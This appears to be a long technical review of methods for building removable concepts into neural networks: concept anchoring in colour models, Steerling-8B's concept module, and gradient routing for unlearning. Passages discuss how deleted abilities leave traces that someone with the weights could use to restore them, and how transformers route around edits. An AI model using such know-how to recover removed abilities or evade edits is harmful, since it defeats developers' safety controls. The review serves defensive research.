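The choice hardly matters for suppression, because even the worst run was fairly selective, but it matters a lot for weight ablation, where the damage to a colour in the worst run was almost unrelated to its similarity to red. Fraser and Wielopolski also observed the cubic relationship behind these ablation scores before trying to explain it, so it is weaker evidence of predictability than the square they derived for suppression.

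The average over the 60 runs is a better guide than the best run to what a single attempt would achieve. A developer could reasonably train several small networks, test the edit on each and keep the one that works, since training one took about a minute and a half. Training a large language model 60 times to get one good deletion would be impractical. The paper reports the average only for R², not for red's error.

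All 60 runs in each experiment produced the intended arrangement, with red at its anchor, so placing the concept was much more reliable than deleting it. The copying error before any edit was close to zero, so the extra penalties did no visible harm to the main task. However, they made training longer than such a simple task would otherwise need, according to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*.

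The experiments do not test searching for red in an ordinary colour autoencoder after training. A difference of means might find a good direction there because the latent space is so small. The results show that anchoring makes a clean edit possible, but not that it works better than the search it is meant to replace.

### Choosing what replaces the deleted concept

Fraser and Wielopolski attributed the uneven ablation results to rescaling. The numbers left for red after ablation are small and depend on chance during training, so scaling them up to full length can move red almost anywhere. They suggested adapting optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. This method replaces a component with a well-chosen constant instead of just deleting it.

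In July 2026 Fraser reported on the funding site Manifund that a similar idea had solved the problem. He repeated the deletion of red in a five-dimensional autoencoder and found that the large variation between runs disappeared once he defined a target to redirect the deleted concept to. The update gives no figures, so it is unclear how close the average run now comes to the best one.

The result is plausible, because a fixed target removes the step that depended on chance. A fixed target would not help if another colour still used red's dimension, but the repulsive terms are meant to prevent that. The developer also has to choose what replaces the concept. Grey is an obvious replacement for red, but deception has no such neutral counterpart. A model could replace a deceptive answer with an honest one, a refusal or nonsense, and these would have very different consequences.

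Deletion may also leave traces. In the example above, the encoder's output for red had a length of about 5 before the ablation and 0.1 after it. Someone with access to the weights could look for inputs that give unusually short outputs to find out what the developer had removed. Fraser and Wielopolski raise this risk and suspect that SCA's tidy geometry could make it worse. Cutting the dimension out of the network gives the same outputs as zeroing its weights and hides the empty slot, but they expect the removed concept to have still left detectable traces in the remaining dimensions. They leave open whether an attacker could use such traces to restore the concept.

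## Anchoring a concept in a small transformer

In mid-2026 Fraser repeated the experiment with red in a transformer. Training put red where he wanted it, and the model did its task about as accurately as before. He has not yet published any attempt to suppress or delete red in this model, so the experiments don't show whether anchoring makes a concept easier to remove from a transformer.

### A language of colour equations

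The transformer learns a language of equations, such as "red + blue = purple", by predicting the answers. Mixing two colours averages their red, green and blue values, so red (1, 0, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1) give (0.5, 0, 0.5), a purple. The vocabulary has 216 colours, from six levels each of red, green and blue. Each colour is a single token, and the model never receives its red, green and blue values.

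The network has four layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. It is a simplified version of nGPT, a 2024 transformer design that rescales its hidden states to length one, as the colour autoencoders do. According to Fraser and Wielopolski, nGPT trains 4 to 20 times faster, so this rescaling needn't be a handicap in a real language model.

Fraser first trained several models without an anchor to find a suitable vocabulary. Early vocabularies combined colour names with web codes such as "#f00" for red. Models trained on them could work out answers written as codes, but they couldn't name the answer to an equation they hadn't seen in training, probably because the vocabularies had too few named colours. With 216 names and no codes, the model solved new equations almost perfectly.

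He then looked for the colours in the model's embeddings. For each colour, he fitted a linear probe to the other 215 and used it to estimate the missing colour's red, green and blue content. When plotted, the estimates formed a recognisable cube, with black and white at opposite corners. The model had learned how the colours relate to one another from the equations alone.

None of the 64 dimensions in this model represented red. Every colour was nearly at right angles to each dimension, as expected of arbitrary directions in a space that size, so Fraser could reserve the first dimension for red without displacing much.

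The vocabulary makes the test easier than it might appear. Fraser remarked that a language with one token per concept isn't a good test of a transformer, because the geometry is already in the embedding table before any layer runs. He also trained unanchored models on colours spelled with random letters, as in "vsqv + tefq = mnih", and they learned the task well. But the anchored models used whole-word colours, so anchoring was partly a matter of moving one row of the embedding table.

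### Labels for whole lines

In the autoencoder, each colour had a single latent state, so labelling the colour also identified the state to pull towards the anchor. But a five-token equation in a four-layer transformer has about 25 hidden states, counting the embeddings, and a developer has to decide which of them should point at the anchor. Fraser's earlier plan, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, did not settle whether to anchor concepts in the residual stream or in the vectors that determine which positions attention reads. He chose the residual stream and applied the penalty at every layer.

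Fraser also made the labels vaguer, to resemble those a language model's developer might have. Someone labelling web text may know that a post contains a lie without knowing which words express it, so he labelled whole equations. At first the label depended only on the equation's first colour. As in the autoencoders, pure red led to a label 8% of the time, and similar colours did so less often.

About 0.12% of all training lines had a label. If all colours are equally common, one line in 216 starts with pure red, and the 8% of those lines that were labelled make up 0.037% of the training data. This agrees with Fraser's figure that pure red accounted for 31% of the labelled lines. The ten reddest colours together accounted for 85%.

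In the transformer experiments, a weak pull on every token of a labelled passage was not enough, though Fraser and Wielopolski had suggested it might be.

### From one penalty to a working recipe

Fraser preregistered each of his six anchored experiments, fixing the method, hypotheses and success criteria in advance. Several hypotheses failed, and he used the failures to design the experiments that followed.

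He first used only the anchor penalty, averaged over all the states in the labelled lines. Probing showed that red was where he had put it, but the other colours had also moved towards the anchor. When a line started with red, the states at all its positions pointed towards the anchor, including those at the plus and equals signs.

A likely reason is that the lines share tokens. Pulling on every state in "red + blue = purple" also pulls on blue and on the plus sign, and the plus sign has the same embedding in every line. The task does little to stop other colours from drifting towards the anchor, because the model can still tell colours apart if they all share a component. But suppressing red would then also damage the colours that had drifted.

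Next, Fraser tested two remedies. One was the anti-subspace penalty from the autoencoders, which pushes every state out of the reserved dimension. The other limited the pull to the first colour in the equation. Each helped separate red from the other colours. Limiting the pull worked better, and using both gave some further improvement. But limiting the pull requires knowing which token carries the concept, and a developer working with ordinary text usually wouldn't know that.

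Repulsion can push the other tokens away without also dislodging red because the tokens differ in how often they are pulled towards the anchor. Every line contains a plus sign, but only 0.12% of all lines have a label, compared with 8% of lines that start with pure red. Red in first position is therefore pulled towards the anchor about 67 times as often as the plus sign, relative to how often repulsion acts on each.

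Fraser then varied the strength and timing of the repulsion. Keeping it strong for longer stopped the other colours from drifting and preserved the gap between them and red, which no earlier setting had done. It was still unclear whether the colours in between were well graded, that is, whether orange was partly aligned with the anchor and yellow less so.

### Letting the penalty find the red token

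The fourth experiment removed the need to specify a token. Instead of averaging the anchor penalty over a line, Fraser combined the states' penalties with mellowmax, used here as a soft minimum. If d is a state's distance from the anchor (one minus the cosine), the penalty for a line is

line penalty = −(1/ω) × log(average of e^(−ωd))

where ω sets how sharply the penalty concentrates on the nearest state. Suppose that in "red + blue = purple" the state for red is at a distance of 0.2 and the other four states are at a distance of 1. A plain average gives each state 20% of the pull. In the soft minimum, each state's share is proportional to e^(−ωd). With ω = 5, this is 0.368 for red and 0.007 for each of the others, so red gets

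0.368 / (0.368 + 4 × 0.007) = 93%

of the pull, and each of the others gets less than 2%. With a softer setting of ω = 1, red gets 36% and the others 16% each.

The anchor pulls the nearest state most strongly, which brings that state even closer. At the start of training, all states are about equally far from the anchor, so the pull is almost even. Red presumably gets closer than the others first because it appears in labelled lines much more often than chance would predict, and the feedback then widens the gap.

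At the embedding, the pull settled on the first colour, although nothing directed it there. Colours unrelated to red stayed about as far from the anchor direction as in the unanchored models, and the grading improved. Only the softest pooling kept the colours graded in every run, perhaps because sharper pooling settles too early on whichever state is closest.

Alignment with the anchor rose with redness along an S-shaped curve. The target Fraser used for scoring was closer to the smooth response he had seen when suppressing red in autoencoders, and he doesn't know which shape is better. He also doesn't know whether the first colour is still the right place for the concept in the deeper layers. By then the model has to bring information about both colours to the equals sign, where it predicts the answer.

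In the fifth experiment, either colour in the equation could trigger the label. The pull selected the red one in each line, and red ended up as well separated from the other colours as when Fraser specified the position for the penalty. This is the most encouraging result for language models because it shows that a developer can anchor a concept without marking the tokens that carry it.

However, red can appear in only two places in an equation, and a single token fully expresses it, whereas a lie may depend on a whole sentence or on a fact stated three paragraphs earlier. The soft minimum might then select a word that often accompanies lies in the labelled texts rather than a state that represents deception.

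The last experiment tested which parts of the recipe were necessary, since Fraser had carried over some of its schedules from the autoencoder experiments. The anchor penalty could stay at a constant strength, and half as many passes through the training data were enough. The repulsion did need its schedule, because a constant repulsion with the same total strength over training spoiled the grading. The simplified recipe has fewer settings to tune by hand than the autoencoder experiments had.

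### What the anchor costs

The share of equations the anchored models answered exactly right stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Fraser also looked for the point where anchoring starts to harm accuracy, and his main experiments were well below it. Linear probes recovered the colour cube from the anchored models about as well as from the unanchored ones, although that comparison was noisy.

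This is good evidence that anchoring one concept does little harm to the model, even in a space of only 64 dimensions. The effect of anchoring many concepts is unknown. Each would need its own reserved place and penalties, and Fraser expects that with enough concepts, the competing penalties would make training difficult or reduce accuracy.

### Ways around an edit

Unlike the autoencoders, a transformer can recover information that an edit removes. If a developer removes red from the state at the equals sign after the second layer, attention in the third layer can copy it back from the state at the word "red", which still contains it.

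Editing the states at every position blocks this route, because attention can only read what the states contain. Information about red could still remain in the other 63 dimensions, and the colour task encourages this. White contains as much red light as pure red does, and the model has to account for this when it mixes white with blue. But white doesn't count as red, so training keeps it away from the anchor, and the model must represent white's red content elsewhere. It may represent the red content of pure red there too.

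How much this matters depends on how closely pure red aligns with the anchor. The network's rescaling could also enlarge whatever an edit leaves behind, as it did after weight ablation in the autoencoders. Before trying any edit, Fraser could fit a probe to the other 63 dimensions to see whether red can still be identified from them.

Anchoring might also miss some of the forms a concept takes. In one unanchored experiment, he trained a model on both colour names and web codes, but never on both in the same equation. The model learned both kinds of equation well, but it represented a named colour as a unit and a code as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Even a model that learned to mix names with codes kept the two representations separate. Anchoring "red" with labels on the names might therefore leave the model's representation of "#f00" unchanged. Labelling both would be easy here,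 but a concept like deception has far more forms, and a developer may not think of them all.

Larger models give further reason for concern, as Fraser and Wielopolski cite a 2019 study in which networks compensated for ablations by routing around them. Shone and Dunlap found that a language model recalls facts through several paths, but that the neurons on those paths generally represented concepts related to the fact. A developer might therefore at least be able to recognise a bypass.

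Editing every layer could make the effects harder to predict. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *RESAE* that the states at different layers are strongly coupled, so replacing several at once can produce interactions that single-layer tests don't predict. This also weakens the claim that a developer can calculate an edit's side effects in advance, since the geometry describes one state at a time.

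Fraser expects that suppressing red will reduce accuracy to near chance on equations that contain red and leave the others unaffected. Chance is hard to define here. A random guess would be right once in 216 tries, but a model given only the second colour, blue for example, could rule out many answers and do better. A fair baseline would be a model given the same equations with the red token hidden. If the edited model did clearly better than that, it would still be using information about red.

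### Recognising without producing

Fraser plans to anchor an operation next, such as addition, instead of a colour, and to test suppression at different layers. *SCA2* also describes a more ambitious experiment, in which the model completes equations and judges whether finished ones are true, as in "red + blue = purple TRUE". Fraser wants to know whether suppression can stop the model from completing equations while leaving it able to check them. The resulting model would stand in for one that can "recognize a behavior without being able to produce it", such as a model that can detect deception but can't deceive.

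The two abilities may be hard to separate, because the obvious way to check an answer is to work it out and compare, which requires the same knowledge of red. But related abilities are sometimes separate in language models. For example, after an edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but still continued it fluently.

Passing the test would also need careful interpretation. The model completes an equation at the equals sign but judges it one token later, after the answer. An edit confined to the equals sign could therefore block completion while attention carried information about red past the edit to the later position. The model would then pass because of the same bypass that makes removal unreliable. That might be acceptable for a developer who controls how the model runs, but someone with access to the weights could presumably use the remaining knowledge to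 restore the lost ability.

### The step to language models

Fraser is staying with colours for now because a failure would be easier to interpret. If anchoring failed in a language model, the cause might be the method, the labels, the data or the training set-up. He next plans to train a small language model from scratch, starting with fairly simple targets such as sentiment, formality and refusal. Sycophancy is the leading candidate for the first real safety target. Later he wants to add anchors to an existing open model by fine-tuning it.

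Jesse Hoogland, who runs the AI safety research organisation Timaeus, recommended the project to a funder, who supported it. He disclosed a conflict of interest because he had previously employed Fraser as a research engineer. Hoogland considers using interpretability to guide training important and badly neglected, because he worries that harmful structure is hard to remove once a model has learned it. He also thinks that work on gradient routing has shown that small, independent teams can make progress in this area.

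He worried most that nobody would take notice, since the autoencoder results had received very little attention. He also saw a risk that Fraser would move to small language models too late and to large ones too soon. He was wary of going straight to a concept as abstract as deception and asked which simpler interventions Fraser could demonstrate in small language models first. He suggested spending more time on small models, even if that meant dropping the last stage of the plan.

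Fraser agreed about starting with simpler concepts, but kept the colour experiments as the next step. I think this order makes sense for the first suppression test, which should be quick to run on models he has already trained. After that, the case for staying with colours is weaker, because they are neatly labelled, single-token concepts and so leave out much of what could make anchoring fail in ordinary text.

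## Language models trained with labelled concepts built in

Fraser has not yet anchored a concept in a model of ordinary language. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, has pursued a similar goal with far more labels. It labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, with a direction for each concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own model, which outsiders have tested very little. A developer can look up a concept's direction and calculate exactly how much it adds to the score of the next word. But this calculation covers only the model's last step, and there is weaker evidence that the concepts give good control over the model's behaviour.

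### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first predicts a set of concepts that people understand, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To identify a bird, for example, it might first predict the wing colour and the shape of the beak. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers. After training, a person can correct a predicted concept and see how the answer changes. Ismail and colleagues extended the design to generative models in 2024 and added a set of unlabelled concepts, because a fixed list rarely covers everything that matters.

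Early versions for language were small. Sun and colleagues, for example, used lists of concepts written by ChatGPT to classify reviews and news stories. In February 2025 Bidusa and Markovitch proposed concept layers, which a developer can add to an existing language model. Each layer turns a hidden state into scores on a list of concepts, rebuilds the state from those scores and passes it on. An algorithm picks the concepts from an existing catalogue, so nobody has to label examples. Bidusa and Markovitch reported that the models kept their performance and that changing the scores had meaningful effects. Their method starts from a trained model, whereas Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with its concepts from the beginning.

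### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs derived its list of concepts from the kind of text it planned to train on. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and used an open language model, Mistral Small 3.1, to write 10 to 15 tags for each. Software grouped the 14 million different tags by similarity. The company then used the same language model to identify which groups were coherent, name them and help merge near-duplicates. It trained a smaller model on 2.3 million labelled chunks and used it to label the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

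The list has 33,732 entries. About 33,600 describe subject matter, such as the legal relations between tenants and landlords. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 are categories relevant to alignment. A subject label for fraud would mark a news report about a swindler, but a developer who wants to stop a model from deceiving people needs a label for text that deceives its reader.

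The labels are also noisy. A language model rated the automatic labels on new text from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), and the average was 2.94. The concept names did better. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people saw each concept's most typical words and rated how well different names fitted them. The generated names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

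### The concept module

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, although it fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. The concept module sits between the last layer and the table of weights that produces the word scores. It splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

h = known part + unknown part + residual

For the known part, a small network uses h to compute an activation between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept. The module multiplies each concept's learned direction by its activation and adds up the results. The unknown part works the same way, but with 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model can use for other patterns. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), these include British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. The residual is whatever the other two parts do not capture.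 The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time.

A word's score is the dot product of h with that word's weights, so each part of h contributes separately to the score. Suppose the final state for "The ripe tomato is" is (3, 2) and the weights for "red" are (1, 2). The score for "red" is then 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the module might split it as follows.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "red" |
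|---|---|---|
| "Colour": activation 0.8, direction (1, 2) | (0.8, 1.6) | 4.0 |
| "Cooking": activation 0.5, direction (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 7.0 |

If a developer sets "colour" to zero and keeps the other parts as they are, the score for "red" falls to exactly 3. If the weights for "sliced" are (2, 0), its score falls from 6 to 4.4, so "sliced" now scores higher than "red". The developer can calculate these changes before making the edit.

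The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. A sparse autoencoder on the last layer of an ordinary model would also give an exact split if its error counted as a separate part. Without an edit, the three parts always add up to the original state, so all the information in that state still reaches the output and the module isn't really a bottleneck. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, diagrams the architecture and describes Steerling as "a residual model".

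Training therefore has to make the model use the concepts. Guide Labs randomly dropped the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it. By the end of the main training stages, the known and unknown concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores, ignoring their signs. In the example above, this figure would be 6.2/7, or 89%. The 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, which are unlabelled, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on the labelled ones. Guide Labs kept the residual in the final model. Removing it would raise the figure to 100%, but in a smaller model this cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 36% to 31%.

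### Four losses and concept leakage

The main training loss has four terms with equal weights:

loss = language modelling + concept + reconstruction + independence

The language modelling term rewards the model for filling in the blanks correctly. The concept term compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the module calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once in it. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. The model has to learn which token carries the concept, as Fraser's transformer did with labels for whole equations.

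The reconstruction term trains the unknown part to match the hidden state minus the labelled concepts. The independence term penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, which discourages the unknown part from storing second copies of labelled concepts. A second copy of "colour", for example, would tend to rise and fall with the original, increasing the penalty. At first a copy could still end up in the residual, so the company later extended the penalty to the residual. A copy could still go unpenalised if its relation to the original is non-linear or if only earlier layers use it. After instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests, the measured dependence between the two parts nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86.

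A concept can also include information that its name does not suggest, which is known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The module would still calculate the concept's contribution exactly, but suppressing "sports" would also change what the model writes about men and women.

The language modelling term encourages leakage because it rewards any information that helps predict a word. A reader would treat activations of 0.81 and 0.84 as the same, but the model could use the difference to carry other information. To limit this, the company often replaced the predicted activations with the true labels during training, which left no room for hidden information. In a smaller model, phasing out these replacements early left many concepts with directions that did not fit their names. The words that a direction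 promoted scored about 2.6 out of 5 for how well they matched the concept's name, compared with 3.7 when the replacements continued.

A finished model has no true labels to use, so Guide Labs phased out the replacements over the last 150 billion tokens of training. The match between directions and names stayed at 3.77, where 4 means a good match with minor noise. This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about leakage, because the score covers just the words that each direction promotes most. A better test would check whether the activation of "sports" reveals the gender of the people in a text, but the paper contains no such test.

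### What the concepts cost

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the share would be smaller in a larger model with the same list of concepts. Its effect on performance is harder to estimate. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". They trained models of many sizes with and without the module and fitted curves for how quickly loss falls as compute increases. In left-to-right models, for example, the module changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070. This means that loss fell faster in the models with the module, probably because the smallest ones start at a disadvantage. In a model with 10 million other parameters, the module accounts for 89% of the total.

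These experiments cover a narrower range of compute than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap only by a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Extrapolating from the smaller models with concepts predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72), and measures such as the match between directions and names generally improved with compute. But no one has trained a version of Steerling-8B without the module, so how much the module worsens performance at that size is unknown.

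Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the other models' average of 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six partly different benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five comparable models. The module may have caused some of this difference, but so may the smaller compute budget or the training recipe. For instance, the main training run used a schedule that turned out to hide too many tokens, and MMLU scores fell in the second half of that run.

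### The company's steering tests

Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states at several layers. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an early test of 100 concepts, in which steering raised the average concept grade from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2 but lowered the quality grade from 1.633 to 1.371. The test compared steered text only with unsteered text.

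The later paper adds prompting as a baseline and uses a test based on AxBench. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral Small 3.1 gave each text two grades from 0 to 2, one for the concept and one for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two average grades.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
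| After main training, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Steering also failed for many of the less common concepts. About a third never became active in the module, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model never having encountered an injected concept during training. The result matters for anchoring because it shows that giving a concept a known direction isn't enough to make earlier layers respond to it sensibly.

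The company addressed this by injecting concepts during four short phases of the further training. One extra loss trained the module to activate the injected concept, and another trained the model to assign more probability to words typical of it. In a smaller experiment, adding these phases raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text. Part of Steerling-8B's steering performance therefore comes from training the model to be steered, which a developer could presumably also do with an ordinary model.

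Even after the further training, steering scored slightly lower than prompting had before it. The paper doesn't report how well prompting worked afterwards, when the model had improved in most other respects. It also doesn't compare the built-in directions with other steering vectors, such as a difference of means computed from the same model. That comparison would be the most useful, because the main argument for built-in directions is that they should work better than estimated ones.

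Another weakness is that Mistral Small 3.1, which graded the steered text, also wrote the original tags and concept names. It might be more likely than another model or a person to recognise a concept it had defined.

### Where exact prediction stops

The exact split applies to edits at the module, but steering starts several layers earlier, and the layers in between respond non-linearly to the added vector, as in any transformer. Guide Labs chooses the steering strength so that, if the vector went straight to the output, the largest change in any word's score would equal a fixed target. The actual change can be quite different, although the extra training may make it more predictable.

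An edit at the module has the opposite limitation, because it comes after most of the model's computation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the middle layers of Claude, the model's answer for the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. In Steerling-8B, removing "spider" at the module would probably leave the answer at 8, since earlier layers would already have used the concept to find the number. The edit would mainly stop the model from writing about spiders. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to change the earlier computation too.

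Suppression in Steerling-8B combines two edits. The first subtracts the concept's direction from the hidden states, starting at the same earlier layers as steering. The second directly lowers the scores of words that the direction promotes:

new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here a is the amount by which the concept's direction raises the word's score, and s is the strength of the suppression. The max(0, a) makes the edit one-sided, like the version of suppression that spared cyan in the colour autoencoders. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". This side effect was substantial, even though it could be predicted exactly from the module.

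Lowering word scores works much like a filter on the concept's vocabulary. It can keep a subject out of the text even if the hidden states still represent it fully, so successful suppression doesn't show that the concept has gone from the representation. The paper reports no scores for suppression, only examples. Guide Labs has made much larger claims elsewhere. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concept control as "replacing thousands of safety training examples", and its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents suppression as a way to fix harmful answers, such as instructions for making explosives. These claims need a test with many harmful requests, including some designed to avoid the concept's usual words.

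### An outside test on medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested edits made directly at the module. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether its answers flagged those who needed urgent care. It caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. For each case, the researchers then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with catching that type of danger.

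The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but caused 25 new ones among the 47 cases the model had caught. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, which was not significantly different. The best setting switched the danger-related concepts off, which should have made the model miss more cases.

Much of this poor result for Steerling-8B may be noise. The model originally caught 36% of these cases. If each edit had only made it answer again with the same 36% chance of success, we would expect about 30 corrections and 30 new misses, which is close to the result for random concepts. The unedited answers did involve random sampling, and the paper specifies deterministic generation only for some experiments on another model. This version of Steerling-8B also had no instruction tuning, and its list of concepts is general, not medical as Basu and colleagues state.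 The test shows that these edits did not fix the errors, but it is a poor measure of what the concepts could do on a task the model performs well.

It also shows that an exact calculation at the module may be of little use for predicting behaviour. Basu and colleagues could in principle have predicted how each edit would change the scores for the next token. But whether an answer flags an emergency depends on up to 300 tokens, and each new token changes the input for the next.

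### Dense and sparse labels

Steerling-8B and Sparse Concept Anchoring (SCA) both aim to spare the developer a search for the concept, but they do so in different ways.

| | SCA | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | About 0.1% of examples, for one concept | Nearly all training text, for 33,732 concepts |
| Directions | Fixed before training | Learned during training, then looked up |
| Architecture | No added parts, but hidden states have length one | Added module after the last layer |
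| Place in a transformer | Every layer, in Fraser's colour model | After the last layer |
| Edits tested | Suppression and deletion, in colour autoencoders | Amplification with scores, suppression by example |

Sparse labels take much less work when a developer cares about only a few concepts. Dense labels help a developer who doesn't yet know which concepts will matter, because 33,732 labelled concepts are ready to use. A concept that nobody labelled might be among Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts, but someone would have to find and name it after training.

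Another advantage of a fixed direction is that a developer can reserve it for one concept. Steerling-8B has 33,732 labelled directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Its independence loss separates the labelled concepts from the unlabelled ones, but not from each other, so removing "sports" may also weaken "exercise". SCA can push other concepts away from one reserved dimension, although it has done so reliably only with colours. If a developer anchored thousands of concepts, SCA would also have too few dimensions to keep them all at right angles.

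Fraser has presented SCA as the only training-time method whose side effects a developer can predict. Steerling-8B is a counterexample, at least for edits at its module, where a developer can calculate the change in every word's score before making the edit. This prediction is more precise than SCA's, which assumes that the decoder is roughly linear. Fraser could more easily defend the narrower claim that SCA aims to keep side effects small by reserving a direction, with few labels and no added module, whereas Steerling-8B makes them calculable but not necessarily small. Neither method yet lets a developer predict how an edit at an earlier layer of a transformer will change the finished text.

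## Tests of permanent removal in language models

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without suppression, so a developer who wants to permanently remove a dangerous ability has to take it out of the weights. The most successful attempts so far give the ability its own weights during training, then delete those weights. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, this has worked about as well as never training on the subject. Most methods that try to remove knowledge after training appear only to hide it.

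### Gradient routing

During training, software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the current text. This number is the weight's gradient, and the software moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinarily, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), restricts this. In its simplest form, the rule is

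new weight = old weight − η × m × g

where g is the gradient, η is the step size, and m is a mask that the developer sets to 1 or 0 for each combination of text and weight. If m is 0 for every weight outside a reserved group whenever the text is about viruses, only the reserved group learns from that text. The whole model still takes part in predicting it.

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject in three steps. First, they add spare neurons to several layers. Then they train the model from scratch. On tokens labelled as part of the subject, they shrink or block the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that mostly the spare neurons change. Finally, they delete the spare neurons and train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

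One of Cloud and colleagues' experiments came close to concept anchoring. They trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass only through the first dimension of the residual stream in 13 of the 20 layers. Afterwards, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that dimension, and adding a single number there made the model write about California. "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also closely aligned with it, although the experiment had not routed those tokens. This spread helps when labels are incomplete, but it might also have caused damage to what the model knew about Oregon if Cloud and colleagues had deleted the dimension, which they used only for steering.

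One test of deletion used a model with 0.7 billion parameters, in which 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", had been routed to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the damage wasn't selective. After the repair and a brief attempt to restore virology, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so the right token was typically about 17% less likely than before in virology text and 3% less likely elsewhere. The removal had become selective, but most of the model's ability to predict virology text had come back.

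### Why unlabelled examples end up in the same place

A developer with perfect labels could leave the labelled text out of training, so routing is useful only if it also works on text that the labels missed. Cloud and colleagues found that it often does, and they call this effect absorption.

Suppose the reserved neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories. They also respond to unlabelled stories about forests and help predict the next word. If the model gives the right word a probability of p, the gradient on that word's score has size 1 − p. If the reserved neurons raise p from 0.2 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, so the rest of the model gets a much weaker training signal for learning the same thing.

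Absorption requires the reserved neurons to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that gives labelled text a separate sub-network and switches that sub-network off for all other text. Deleting the sub-network removed the subject only when every relevant example had a label.

Cloud and colleagues compared routing with filtering in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. With incomplete labels, routing removed more than filtering did, and more of the removal survived later retraining. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. With complete labels, filtering was the hardest to undo, and routing did no better than RMU, a method applied after training,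 when the researchers corrected for the general damage.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* by masking the gradients of the weights in every transformer layer. The earlier version masked the gradients of activations in a few layers, which disturbed the training of other weights and let some of the labelled knowledge leak into them. The new version, called selective gradient masking, treats each text according to its label.

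| Text | Weights that help predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | All | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

The middle row teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less harm.

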